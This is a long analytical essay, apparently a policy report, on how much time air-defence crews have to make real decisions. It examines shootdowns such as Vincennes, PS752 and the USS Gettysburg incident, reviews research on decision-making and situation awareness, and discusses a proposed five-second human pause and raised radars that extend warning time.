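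Rogers could have waited somewhere between no time and about another minute, less the interceptor's flight time. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in a second endorsement that Rogers was fast approaching the point of no return for the ship's missiles. The time left also depended on what an F-14 might have carried. Fogarty gives a maximum range of 13 miles for Iran's Maverick missiles, and the aircraft had come within that range about half a minute before Rogers fired. But a pilot has to see the target to guide a Maverick, and visibility that morning was 8 to 10 miles. To drop bombs, an F-14 would have had to come within 2 miles, which at 385 knots would have taken another 75 seconds.

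The gunfight took most of the captain's attention in the minutes he had. He considered the boats the more immediate danger and kept his display on them, relying on spoken reports about the aircraft. A hard turn threw books and loose equipment across the control room. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the sailor who checked the airline schedule overlooked Flight 655 partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the two airports were in different time zones.

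Rogers waited, letting the aircraft come 10 miles closer than the line he had announced, because the ship had picked up no radar signals that would identify it as a fighter. Waiting would probably have brought better information in the Tornado case, but it left Rogers with worse information, because the false reports of a descent began only in the last minute or so. Fogarty attributed them partly to stress and to operators who unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected. The consoles showed the correct altitude throughout. Crist pointed out that the officer who passed the reports on to Rogers could have checked them with a glance at the console in front of him, and Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

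Part of the problem was the equipment. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. *Machine Failing* reports that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He lost the argument, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads.

The frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft at the same time. Two of its crew identified it as an airliner, and its captain judged it no threat, partly because he doubted that an F-14 could do much damage to a ship. The comparison is imperfect, because the aircraft was not heading for the Sides and nobody was shooting at the ship, but it suggests that a crew with fewer other demands on it had enough data and time to judge the aircraft correctly.

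Crowe blamed the short time on geography, since even a long-range radar gives little warning next to an airfield. That is true of the ship's position, but the Vincennes had sailed north at high speed that morning to pursue the boats. *Machine Failing* places it inside Iranian territorial waters at the time, although the ship's own radio warnings described it as operating in international waters. Crowe's judgement also needs some caution because his first public account of the shootdown had the aircraft diving at more than 500 miles an hour, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* noted when Fogarty's report came out.

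### Ten seconds in Tehran

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 a few minutes after it left Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. Three days later Amir Ali Hajizadeh, commander of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

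According to the final report by Iran's civil aviation investigators, published in March 2021, the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it with north. The error was more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport appeared on the screen to be approaching Tehran from the south-west. The operator tried to report the target, but the message did not reach the command centre, and he fired without the permission his orders required. He launched the first missile more than half a minute after detecting the airliner and a second about half a minute later.

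The ten seconds may describe only the last stage, after the call had failed. The supposed threat allowed more time than that. The unit had a Tor, a Russian-made short-range system that can hit targets about 12 km away, and a cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second takes 48 seconds to cover that distance. More seconds at the screen would not have corrected the alignment, either. A team of Canadian government experts, which examined the case because many victims were Canadian citizens or residents, put much of the blame on senior officials who kept the airspace open to airliners that night. Both investigations had weaknesses. In the Iranian one, as in Fogarty's, the responsible state investigated its own forces, and the Canadians had no access to the unit or its records.

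### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

On the night of 21 December GMT, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea when it fired at two of the carrier's own jets. The carrier's aircraft had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen a few hours earlier, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles. Gettysburg's crew mistook the returning F/A-18s for missiles. Marine Corps Times reports that both launches took place between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. The first missile destroyed a jet just after its crew ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target.

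If the first jet had been a subsonic sea-skimming missile, the ship would have had about a minute, as in the base case. The mistakes that led to the shot had been made hours and weeks earlier. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been failing for weeks and was down that evening from about six until just after nine. The ship's IFF equipment had also broken down repeatedly, and the crew on duty did not know it was not working. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land and restored it only shortly before the engagement, and the radar aircraft overhead was also having radar trouble. Some of the crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

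Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of joint training among the causes, along with a crew that did not push back forcefully enough on the decision to fire. The investigators held the commanding officer responsible. They judged that the decision was wrong given all the information available to him, even though some constraints on him were beyond his control.

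A veto depends on someone who can recognise the mistake and make themselves heard before the next shot. After the first launch, a voice came over the radio saying, "Stop shooting at us." The officer supervising the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, Marine Corps Times reports, and calls to stop went unheard or ignored. A prompt order could hardly have saved the first jet, but it might have prevented the second launch, which came about a minute after the first. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

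### Crews that acted too late

In the cases described so far, people died or nearly died because a crew fired. Other crews have lost ships or shipmates because they did not fire, and Montgomery's argument for automation is based on that danger.

On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine jets approached the British destroyer HMS Sheffield at low level and launched two Exocets, subsonic sea-skimming missiles much like the one in the base case. One hit Sheffield, killing twenty men, and the ship later sank. Another destroyer, HMS Glasgow, had detected the jets minutes before the impact and warned the fleet. Glasgow's crew went to action stations and fired chaff, clouds of metal strips that decoy a missile's radar, but Sheffield's crew did neither.

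The Royal Navy's board of inquiry explained why those minutes were lost. The Sheffield was transmitting by satellite, which blocked the receiver that should have picked up the jets' radar. The officer in charge of air defence had left the operations room. Commanders aboard the carrier HMS Invincible had heard several false alarms and treated Glasgow's warning as another one. When officers on the Sheffield's bridge finally saw the missile, they watched it approach and did not alert the crew. A quicker crew might still have lost the ship, because the Sheffield's Sea Dart missiles were poor at hitting targets so close to the water. But the crew had time to fire chaff, which takes only seconds.

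The frigate USS Stark had more time. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet flew down the Persian Gulf, and an American radar aircraft passed its track to the Stark for more than half an hour. The Iraqi pilot fired two Exocets, from about 22 and 15 nautical miles. At the base-case speed, the missiles would have taken roughly 140 and 95 seconds to arrive. The Stark's radars did not detect them, and a lookout saw the first one seconds before it hit. The ship's Phalanx, an automatic gun meant to shoot down incoming missiles, was on standby. Thirty-seven sailors died. Iraq was not an enemy of the United States, Iraqi jets often flew that route to attack Iranian shipping, and the crew assumed that this one would pass by. They missed its turn towards the ship and radioed a challenge only when the attack was under way.

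The Navy's response to the attack on the Stark affected the Vincennes a year later. Crowe writes that the Navy revised its rules of engagement after the attack and emphasised to captains that they did not have to be shot at before responding. Fogarty lists the Stark among the reasons behind Rogers's decision to fire. Correcting for the failure to fire made firing by mistake more likely. Similarly, the false alarms before the attack on the Sheffield had made a real one easier to dismiss.

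On 30 January 2024, a Houthi cruise missile got within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down, US officials told CNN. At 290 metres a second, a missile covers that mile in about six seconds. No one could have identified it, weighed the evidence and fired in that time, which supports the case for automatic fire at close range. The incident also shows that the human decision has to come earlier. Somebody aboard the Gravely had made the gun ready before the missile arrived, which nobody aboard the Stark had done. The first public accounts did not establish how the missile came so close, or whether the crew had already fired longer-range interceptors and missed.

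### The engagements that nobody investigates

These cases can refute a claim that a particular crew had no time, and they can show what reduced the time it had. They cannot show how often crews run short of time, because they come from investigations, which navies and armies open after failures. Between October 2023 and December 2024 the Houthis tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times, according to a chart in the Gettysburg investigation, and more than 30 American warships took part in the fighting. Few of those engagements have a public timeline. Many crews may have fired at real missiles with seconds to spare, and many others may have waited and correctly let a friendly aircraft pass.

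The Defense Science Board estimated that, with some 60 Patriot units and 41,000 flights, Patriot radars may have had friendly aircraft in view millions of times. Two of those observations led to fatal shootdowns. Such errors were rare per observation, but crews fired at nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so the error rate per engagement was very high. Neither rate shows how many friendly aircraft a slower procedure would have spared, or how many Iraqi missiles it would have let through.

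Hindsight makes the unused seconds look more obvious than they were. When the British board judged that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, it already knew that the track was a Tornado. If the track had been an anti-radiation missile and the crew had waited, an inquiry into the loss of the battery might have criticised them for the delay.

Some incidents that caused casualties or losses have no usable timeline, so they can't support any conclusion about decision time. For example, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, and all six people aboard ejected safely. Ryan reports in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* that US Central Command called it "an apparent friendly fire incident" and declined to comment further.

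Investigators also tend to look for lost time in the control room, because their witnesses were there. *Machine Failing* points out that investigation boards are usually staffed by serving officers, who are reluctant to implicate senior procurement officials. It counts more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the Vincennes report and none to RCA.

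## How long a person needs to make a real decision

How long a person needs to make a decision depends on what they have to find out and how much they already know at the start. An alert driver can brake for a child in the road in about a second, but the Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute and still shot down a friendly aircraft.

### What counts as a decision

Klein (2008), a psychologist who studies how experts act under pressure, defines a decision as committing to a course of action when plausible alternatives exist, even if the person never compares them. By that definition, an officer who recognises an attack and fires at once has made a decision. Unfortunately, the definition also covers an operator who presses the button only because the screen recommends it.

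Human approval adds something to the machine's recommendation only if four conditions are all met. The operator has to notice the track among all the others. They have to understand what the object probably is and what it will do next. They need evidence or knowledge that the computer lacks, such as a radio call from the pilot or knowing that the enemy has no missile of that type. And they must be able to stop the shot, which requires a working control and a crew that obeys the order.

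A person must notice an aircraft before they can understand what it is doing or project its path, so the times for these steps add up. ARI's essay on the five-second pause uses a standard account of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Its three levels are perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

The need for separate information is easier to overlook. An operator who sees only the computer's label and the data behind it may spot a flaw in the computer's reasoning, but can hardly tell that the data are wrong. Davidovic (2022) argues in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* that oversight can be an illusion even when the operator has plenty of time. Developers test a weapon together with its operators and adjust the display until the operators give the right answers. In Davidovic's example,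 test operators distrust a correct identification whenever the target is next to something that looks like a school bus, so the developers remove the misleading detail. This probably makes the weapon more accurate, but it also removes a detail that might have given operators a good reason to refuse in another case.

### Recognising a pattern and weighing alternatives

*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes the textbook method of making a decision in seven steps, including listing every option, weighting the criteria, scoring each option and adding up the results. Nobody has time to do this with a missile on the way, and experienced people seem to decide without it.

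Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, describes a study of how fire commanders made decisions in more than 30 difficult incidents. They made over 80% of their decisions in less than a minute. The researchers had expected them to compare at least a few options, but they reported comparing none. They recognised the fire as a familiar kind, a typical response came to mind, and they imagined carrying it out. If it seemed likely to work, they acted. If not, they adapted it or thought of another. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision. Recognition is fast and mostly unconscious, whereas imagining the result is slower and deliberate. In Klein's view, relying on recognition alone would be too risky, because the first response that comes to mind is sometimes wrong.

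Naval officers work in much the same way. Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, interviewed 31 experienced Aegis personnel and reconstructed 14 real incidents containing 183 decisions. Of these, 103 were judgements about what was going on. When the officers chose an action, they recognised a suitable one in 95% of cases and compared several in 5%.

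A trained officer may therefore need only a few seconds to decide, without weighing alternatives, when a track fits a familiar pattern. But Aegis doctrine statements also match patterns, and they do it faster. People are most useful when a harmless aircraft happens to fly like an attacker. Quick recognition then gives the wrong answer, so the officer has to find an explanation for all the evidence, including the parts that don't fit the pattern, and this takes longer.

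Both studies depend on what people remembered afterwards. The Vincennes crew misremembered events, and officers may also forget an option that they considered for a second and dropped. The interviews show how experts believe they decide, but not how often they were right or how much worse they would have done with half the time.

### What the Navy's experiments found

After the Vincennes shot down the airliner, the US Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers put naval teams in a simulated control room and had them judge ambiguous contacts in crowded coastal waters.

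Judging what an aircraft is and what its pilot intends is hard, Hutchins and colleagues explain, because an officer with complete data would use about twelve variables, and two or three are rarely enough to settle the question. For example, officers generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as more suspicious, but many aircraft fly in between. Changes over time are more informative than any single reading. Part of the decision time is therefore spent waiting for the aircraft to do something revealing, and training cannot shorten that wait.

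*Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) reports the programme's pilot sessions, in which ten teams worked through scenarios set in the Persian Gulf and made 148 recorded errors. Delays in detecting, monitoring or warning a contact made up about a quarter of them. The most frequent error, with 33 cases, was losing track of the overall tactical situation, and more than half of those cases came from a single scenario. In another 21 cases, team members failed to act on a message from a colleague. Teams also missed chances to learn more about a contact. For example, only one team turned its ship to see whether an approaching aircraft would turn with it. Hutchins and Kowalski hesitated to count such omissions as errors, since the scenarios had no agreed right answer and ended with the aircraft flying away.

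Teams were particularly prone to memory errors. They confused track 7003 with track 7033, or remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, as the Vincennes crew had done.

The programme then tested a display meant to reduce how much officers had to remember. It showed each contact's past path, the range of its weapons and of the ship's own, and the evidence for and against treating it as a threat. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes an experiment in which eight expert teams each worked through four scenarios, two with the new display and two without. At set moments the researchers asked the teams which contacts mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. With the display, the teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario.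 Late in the scenario it made no difference to their answers, perhaps because the threats were obvious by then. Teams using the display also took more of the required defensive actions in time and spent less effort asking each other for basic data.

The display gave the officers a longer decision time without changing the missile, the radar or the distance. A later version has an altitude arrow much like the indicator that Jaffe had wanted for Aegis. Eight teams is a small sample, though, and the researchers could not separate the effects of the display's parts. They also did not vary the time available, so the experiment cannot show how many seconds are enough. It suggests that a crew can use its time better, but it does not show whether the display would have prevented a wrong shot.

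### Drivers and people who take advice from machines

Research on automated cars has measured how many seconds people need to understand a traffic scene. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, showed 34 people animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each one, the participants placed the other cars on a plan of the road and judged their speeds relative to their own car. They placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, up to somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds, and their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

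Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control from the automated system when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between about 2 and about 26 seconds. An average would hide most of that range, and a safety rule has to allow for slow drivers too.

Watching the traffic clips is like being an operator who looks up when an alarm sounds. An officer who has followed a track for a minute already has most of the picture in mind, and reads speed and height from a screen instead of estimating them by eye. But identification is usually the hardest part of the officer's task, and a driver hardly has to do it because cars are easy to recognise.

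Recent experiments on AI advice point to another danger, that people will give up a view they have already formed when a machine disagrees. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of them had been marked and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and overall accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

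*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) varied the time pressure on people solving logic puzzles with several kinds of AI help. The kinds of help that worked best changed under pressure, and a person's general tendency to rely too much on AI was a good predictor of how they used the help.

Neither experiment used trained crews, and a wrong answer put nobody in danger. Holbrook's participants had little time to look at the pictures but were not rushed when considering the robot's opinion, so extra seconds might not have made them more likely to stick to their own answers. They also had no second source to check, so the result is more relevant to an operator whose only evidence is the computer's display than to one who can call another ship.

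### Hawley's account of Patriot crews

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains why a minute can be of so little use to a Patriot crew. After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence branch, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent much of 2004 reading the records, interviewing people and watching crews train.

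In automatic mode, Patriot leaves its operators with little to do except watch. People are poor at watching for rare events over many hours, and their skills fade when they seldom use them. When something unusual happens, they notice it late and then need time to work out what is happening, which uses up part of the one minute. Training could have helped, but after the 1991 Gulf War the Army cut it and staffed the system with less experienced crews, who learned fixed drills and were told to trust the system without question. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, a fully automatic one.

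Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, estimates that becoming merely competent at a job like operating Patriot takes several years of full-time work, and the Army tends to move soldiers to another post before then. It also quotes the Pentagon's director of operational testing, who found that Patriot demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard produced.

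If Hawley is right, giving such a crew more time should help little. The loss of the American F/A-18 in 2003 is close to a test of this, because commanders had added a pause in some units after the Tornado was shot down. These units kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire until someone had taken a second look. When a false missile track appeared, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. A longer pause would have helped only if somebody had used it to check the track or the mode.

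The Tornado case suggests the opposite. If the British board was right that waiting would probably have corrected the computer's label, extra seconds would have helped even a badly trained crew, because the new evidence would have appeared on the screen without anyone looking for it. Hawley's conclusion therefore applies only when new evidence won't appear on its own, such as when the computer is tracking something that does not exist or the only contrary evidence is at another headquarters. In those cases, extra time helps only if someone knows to ask.

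The Army later replaced the standby arrangement with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires the operator to explicitly approve each engagement. It also taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, mostly when events didn't follow the script.

Hawley's evidence is two shootdowns, an investigation and more than 35 years of close observation. An experiment that gave well-trained and poorly trained Patriot crews the same tracks and varied the time they had to decide would settle the matter, but nobody appears to have run one. Hawley does not want a person to approve every engagement, because operators who distrust the system and intervene too often could lose the battle against a large salvo of ballistic missiles.

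### The five-second proposal

ARI wants Congress to write its five-second pause before machine-recommended attacks into law. Commanders could waive the pause when a mission required it, as long as Congress was notified, as it is of some cyber operations and covert actions. Defences for which any delay is unacceptable would be exempt. The armed forces could always set a longer pause. ARI says five seconds is necessary for judgement but not sufficient, because operators also need training, a display that shows the reasons for a recommendation, and superiors who expect them to question it.

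The five-second figure has weak support. ARI says that people cannot build even minimal awareness in less than about three seconds, and that the benefit of more time tails off after about seven. It draws on research about drivers, and the longer report cites Lu, Coster and de Winter. But they tested no five-second clip. Their participants' sense of the layout kept improving until 7 to 12 seconds, and their sense of speed took longer still, so five seconds is too short for either.

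For an upper limit, ARI cites research in which position updates that arrived about ten seconds late made it harder to tell friend from foe. But a soldier who sees friendly troops' positions from ten seconds ago has a different problem from an operator who spends ten seconds studying a current track.

ARI also relies on its doubtful ten-second figure for the Tornado case. The longer report cites *Patriot Wars* for the figure, but Hawley doesn't give it there. Even if it were right, it would be weak support for five seconds, because ARI says that almost ten were too few.

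The exemption for inbound munitions is a more serious difficulty. It makes sense for a grenade about to hit a tank, but in air defence the operator often has to decide whether the object is a munition at all. In the Tornado, F/A-18 and Gettysburg cases, the machine or the crew mistook an aircraft for a missile, so the pause would not have applied if the exemption depended on that identification. A law could instead exempt named systems that only shoot at projectiles, such as those on armoured vehicles. Patriot and Aegis would then have to wait unless a commander used the waiver, as most commanders probably would in a war against an enemy with many missiles.

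Critics can object that a compulsory pause could make American forces lose a fight if China or Russia fields weapons that do not wait. ARI replies that American systems already work with delays in their data links and computers. This shows that armed forces can tolerate some delay, but a compulsory pause would add to it. ARI also says that Aegis and Patriot give their supervisors a few seconds at most, and offers this as proof that fast systems can keep a human role. By ARI's own account of human attention, though, some of those windows would be too short for a real decision.

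The five-second pause makes more sense for slower targets, such as the fast attack boat approaching a carrier group at the start of ARI's essay. At 45 knots, the boat would cover only about 115 metres in that time. In thirty seconds it would still cover only about 700 metres, and someone would have time to check the identification with another source. A single pause length for all weapons is therefore too short when there is plenty of time and too long when there is little. The proposal is still attractive because it places the burden of proof on anyone who wants to remove the human decision, who would have to ask for an exception and justify it.

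### How much the base-case crew could do

The crew has 57 seconds against the subsonic missile. Going by the traffic clips, an operator who hasn't been following the situation might need 10 to 20 seconds to understand it, which leaves more than half a minute to send an IFF query, ask another ship and see whether the track changes. An officer who is already watching that part of the sea would need much less time. A lone sea-skimming missile is also easy to recognise, since airliners don't fly so low. Making a good decision in 57 seconds would be harder if the object were flying higher, on a course that a returning fighter might take.

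A five-second pause would fit easily. If the ship otherwise fired as soon as it could, the pause would bring the interception closer to the ship, from 17.6 km to 16.5 km. If eight missiles arrived together, pausing for each in turn would take 40 of the 57 seconds. If the pauses ran at the same time, the operator would have five seconds to judge all eight missiles.

The 2 seconds available against the Mach 3 missile are too short for a real decision by any of these measures. An operator with a finger on the button could react to an alarm in that time, but could not check whether it was right. With a five-second pause, the interception would happen about 3.4 km from the ship, closer than the 5 km limit.

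Against the Mach 3 missile, an operator would have more time to veto an engagement than to approve one. Hawley notes that a Patriot operator can abort an interceptor in flight. Suppose the base-case ship could do the same, and fired automatically as soon as it had a track. The interceptor would launch 5 seconds later and meet the missile about 6 seconds after that, so the operator would have about 11 seconds to stop the engagement instead of 2 to approve it. Against the subsonic missile, firing at once would cut the operator's time from 57 seconds to about 25. Eleven seconds might be enough to notice a late IFF reply and abort, but probably not to call another ship and wait for an answer. An operator who aborted by mistake would have no time for a second shot.

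## Gaining time by moving the sensor

The base-case crew has 2 seconds against a Mach 3 missile because the ship's radar stands 20 metres above the sea. A radar in an aircraft can detect the same missile much earlier. Suppose the aircraft circles above the ship at 7,600 metres (about 25,000 feet, a usual height for a carrier's radar plane) and nothing else in the base case changes.

1. The square roots of 7,600 and 5 are 87.2 and 2.2. They add up to 89.4, which puts the horizon at about 368 km instead of 27.6 km.
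2. The subsonic missile needs 1,253 seconds to reach the 5 km line. Subtracting the usual 20.6 seconds for the interceptor and the equipment leaves a decision time of about 20 minutes.
3. The Mach 3 missile needs 356 seconds, which leaves a little over 5½ minutes.

Even the shorter of these times is enough to call another ship, send several IFF queries and see whether the object turns. The missile's speed hasn't changed, so the 2 seconds resulted from the radar's position.

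The horizon grows with the square root of height, so the first few thousand metres extend it the most. A radar on a tethered balloon at 10,000 feet (3,050 metres), well under half the aircraft's height, has a horizon of 237 km against the same missile. That leaves 13 minutes against the subsonic missile and about 3½ minutes against the fast one.

### What the 20 minutes assume

The calculation assumes that the aircraft is always in position, that its radar can distinguish the missile from the waves below, and that a data link carries the result to the ship without delay.

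Detection is the most doubtful of these. An echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so for the same radar, the missile's echo is about 30,000 times weaker at 368 km than at 27.6 km. A radar that looks down also receives strong reflections from the sea. But even if the radar detects the missile at only half the horizon distance, the crew still has 10 minutes against the subsonic missile and about 2½ minutes against the Mach 3 one.

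The calculation also assumes that the missile is launched from at least 368 km away. The Iraqi pilot who hit the Stark fired the first Exocet from 22 nautical miles, or 41 km. Against a missile launched from that distance, a raised radar would extend the base-case decision time from 57 seconds to only about 100. Most of the benefit in such a case comes from tracking the aircraft carrying the missile, as a radar plane did for the Stark.

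### Warning and fire control

A distant radar can warn a ship's crew that something is coming, so they start identifying it sooner. If its data is good enough, it can also guide an interceptor to a target the ship cannot detect.

Warning is easier than guidance because it can use older and less precise data. A position that is a few seconds old, or wrong by a kilometre, is still useful to someone working out what the object is. But in 10 seconds a subsonic missile moves 2.9 km and a Mach 3 missile more than 10 km, so an interceptor sent to a position 10 seconds old might miss the target.

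The next table compares the two uses in the base case. The last row assumes an interceptor that can reach 100 km, a round number chosen for illustration.

| Arrangement | Decision time, subsonic | Interception, subsonic | Decision time, Mach 3 | Interception, Mach 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's radar alone | 57 s | 5 km | 2 s | 5 km |
| Aircraft warns, ship's radar guides | 20 min | 17.6 km | 5½ min | 5.8 km |
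| Aircraft warns and guides | 13 min | 100 km | 2¼ min | 100 km |

Warning alone gives the crew nearly all the time for judgement. They can identify the missile while it is still below the ship's horizon and decide to fire as soon as the ship's own radar detects it. But the ship would then intercept the Mach 3 missile less than a kilometre outside the 5 km limit, and a small equipment delay would make the interception too late. Fire control from the aircraft allows interception much farther from the ship and leaves time for more shots, but to use the interceptor's full range, the crew has to decide earlier.

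### The Mountain Top trials

The US Navy tested the second use in Hawaii in January and February 1996. In *Mountain Top*, Zinger and Krill trace the idea to a mid-1970s plan for a ship to fire a missile towards an F-14 fighter, whose radar would then guide the missile for the last part of its flight. They worked at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which helped to design the system and ran the tests, so they had a stake in the result.

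The fire control radars of the time were too heavy for an aircraft, so engineers used a mountain instead. They put a search radar and a fire control radar at an abandoned NASA site in Kokee Park on the island of Kauai, 3,800 feet (1,160 metres) above the sea. Another radar with IFF equipment stood on a lower ridge. By the formula, a radar at Kokee's height has a horizon of 149 km against the base-case missile, which allows a decision time of 8 minutes, or 2 minutes against a missile flying at Mach 3.

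The cruiser USS Lake Erie was to shoot at small jet drones beyond its radar horizon. Its interceptor, the SM-2, had no radar transmitter, so in the last part of its flight it homed on the reflection of a beam that another radar had to point at the target. The horizon would have blocked a beam from the ship, just as it blocked the ship's search radar. Equipment on the mountain therefore had to supply both the tracking data and the beam.

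In each test, a drone flew out 80 nautical miles, turned back and descended. The search radar on the mountain detected it and sent its measurements to the ship. When the ship's operator ordered an engagement, the network directed the fire control radar to the drone. The ship used data from the mountain to launch the interceptor and steer it close to the drone. The fire control radar then illuminated the drone.

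Zinger and Krill describe three such engagements, all successful. In the first, the interceptor hit the drone directly, which they call the first interception of a low-flying target beyond the firing ship's horizon. In the second, the drone flew towards the ship and across the mountain's line of sight, and the interceptor damaged it. In the third, the drone approached in line with both the ship and the mountain. This geometry was simpler, but the engineers had predicted that the drone's echo would fade at some distances, where the echo that comes straight back and the one that bounces off the sea partly cancel each other. The drone was passing through one of these zones when the operator ordered the engagement, and the fire control radar could not find it. The network reported the failure to the ship, the operator waited and repeated the order, and the interceptor hit the drone.

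That first failed order is the most useful result on decision time. The operator could try again because the drone was still far away, which a crew with 2 seconds could not have done. The extra time from a raised radar therefore also protects against equipment faults, including faults in the radar itself.

Lang (2018), in *SMDC History*, an official Army account, reports that the Lake Erie fired four missiles and destroyed four targets. Zinger and Krill describe only three beyond-the-horizon shots, and neither they nor Lang explains the difference. Lang adds that the interceptions took place at more than three times the usual distance.

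In its part of the trials, the Army hung a prototype seeker for the newest Patriot missile under a transport aircraft and fed it data from the mountain. It fired nothing and simulated the rest of the flight on a computer. Lang reports 112 of these virtual engagements. The missile would have succeeded in 101 and failed in two, and the other nine did not count because of problems unrelated to the system.

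Later tests used a network of three cruisers, a radar aircraft and other units. Two ships used a third ship's radar to fire almost simultaneously at two drones. In a mock battle with twelve fighters, the network kept each aircraft's identity attached to its track despite heavy jamming. This result is more relevant to errors like those over Kuwait than the record interceptions are, because a crew that loses track of which aircraft is which has to identify them all again.

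The trials established that the method works physically, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform in a surprise attack. The drones flew below the speed of sound and at known times. The missiles were modified, and engineers had already tested their seekers on the same flight paths. The radar was also on a mountain, which avoided the movement, fuel limits and weight limits of an aircraft. The trials did not test whether operators made better decisions with the extra minutes, because every target in the firing tests was known to be a drone.

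### What the Navy and the Army fielded

The network in the trials was the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which the Navy began to deploy formally later in 1996. Older data links exchange finished tracks, which arrive late and may contain one ship's mistakes. CEC units send each other the individual radar measurements and IFF replies, and a computer on each ship combines them, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. Every ship therefore has the same picture, which is usually better than its own radar could provide. The system also recommends an identity for each track, so part of the judgement about identity is made before the crew sees the picture.

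The Navy then moved the raised radar from the mountain to an aircraft. Its Naval Integrated Fire Control-Counter Air system combines CEC, Aegis ships and the E-2D, a propeller-driven radar plane that flies from carriers. The first carrier group with the system deployed in 2015. The system uses a newer interceptor, the SM-6, which has its own radar transmitter for the last part of the flight, so the aircraft doesn't have to illuminate the target. The Army has tried something similar. Rumbaugh and Karako's *Extending the Horizon* reports that an F-35 fighter supplied data for a Patriot engagement in July 2021.

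JLENS (the Joint Land Attack Cruise Missile Defense Elevated Netted Sensor System) was an attempt to keep radars in the air more cheaply. It put them on large tethered balloons, or aerostats, one for searching and one for fire control. An aerostat can stay up for weeks without a crew on board. In October 2015 one prototype broke loose in bad weather, drifted from Maryland into Pennsylvania and crashed. The accident discouraged further investment, and the Army ended the programme.

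Rumbaugh and Karako think the lesson of JLENS was taken too far. Smaller aerostats had protected American bases in Afghanistan, where commanders accepted that they would lose some. The two also cite former Defense Secretary Ashton Carter's view that such accidents are usually manageable. US Customs and Border Protection runs a chain of radar balloons along the southern border. JLENS therefore failed because of weather, engineering and low tolerance for accidents, and its failure does not show that a balloon is too low to give useful warning.

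### Aircraft and satellites in 2026

*Eyes in the Sky*, a March 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the American fleet of radar planes as small, old and in demand. It reports that carrier-based E-2s coordinated the defence against Houthi drones and missiles in 2024 and 2025. Before the American strikes on Iran in early 2026, the United States sent more than half of its available E-3s, the Air Force's large radar planes, to the Middle East. The Pentagon has tried to cancel the newer E-7 and is buying a modest number of E-2Ds until satellites can take over some of the work.

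Satellites that track aircraft and missiles in flight could in principle remove the horizon as a limit on detection. The Space Force's first large award for such satellites, worth nearly $4.2 billion, went to SpaceX (Wolfe, 2026, *SpaceX Gets Nearly $4.2 Billion Nod From Space Force For Initial SB-AMTI*). Three more contracts are worth $615 million together (Aviation Week, *Pentagon Awards More Space-Based Airborne Target Tracking Contracts*). In September 2026 the Space Force was still preparing the first launches (SatNews, 2026, *U.S. Space Force Deploys On-Orbit Space Control Weapons*).

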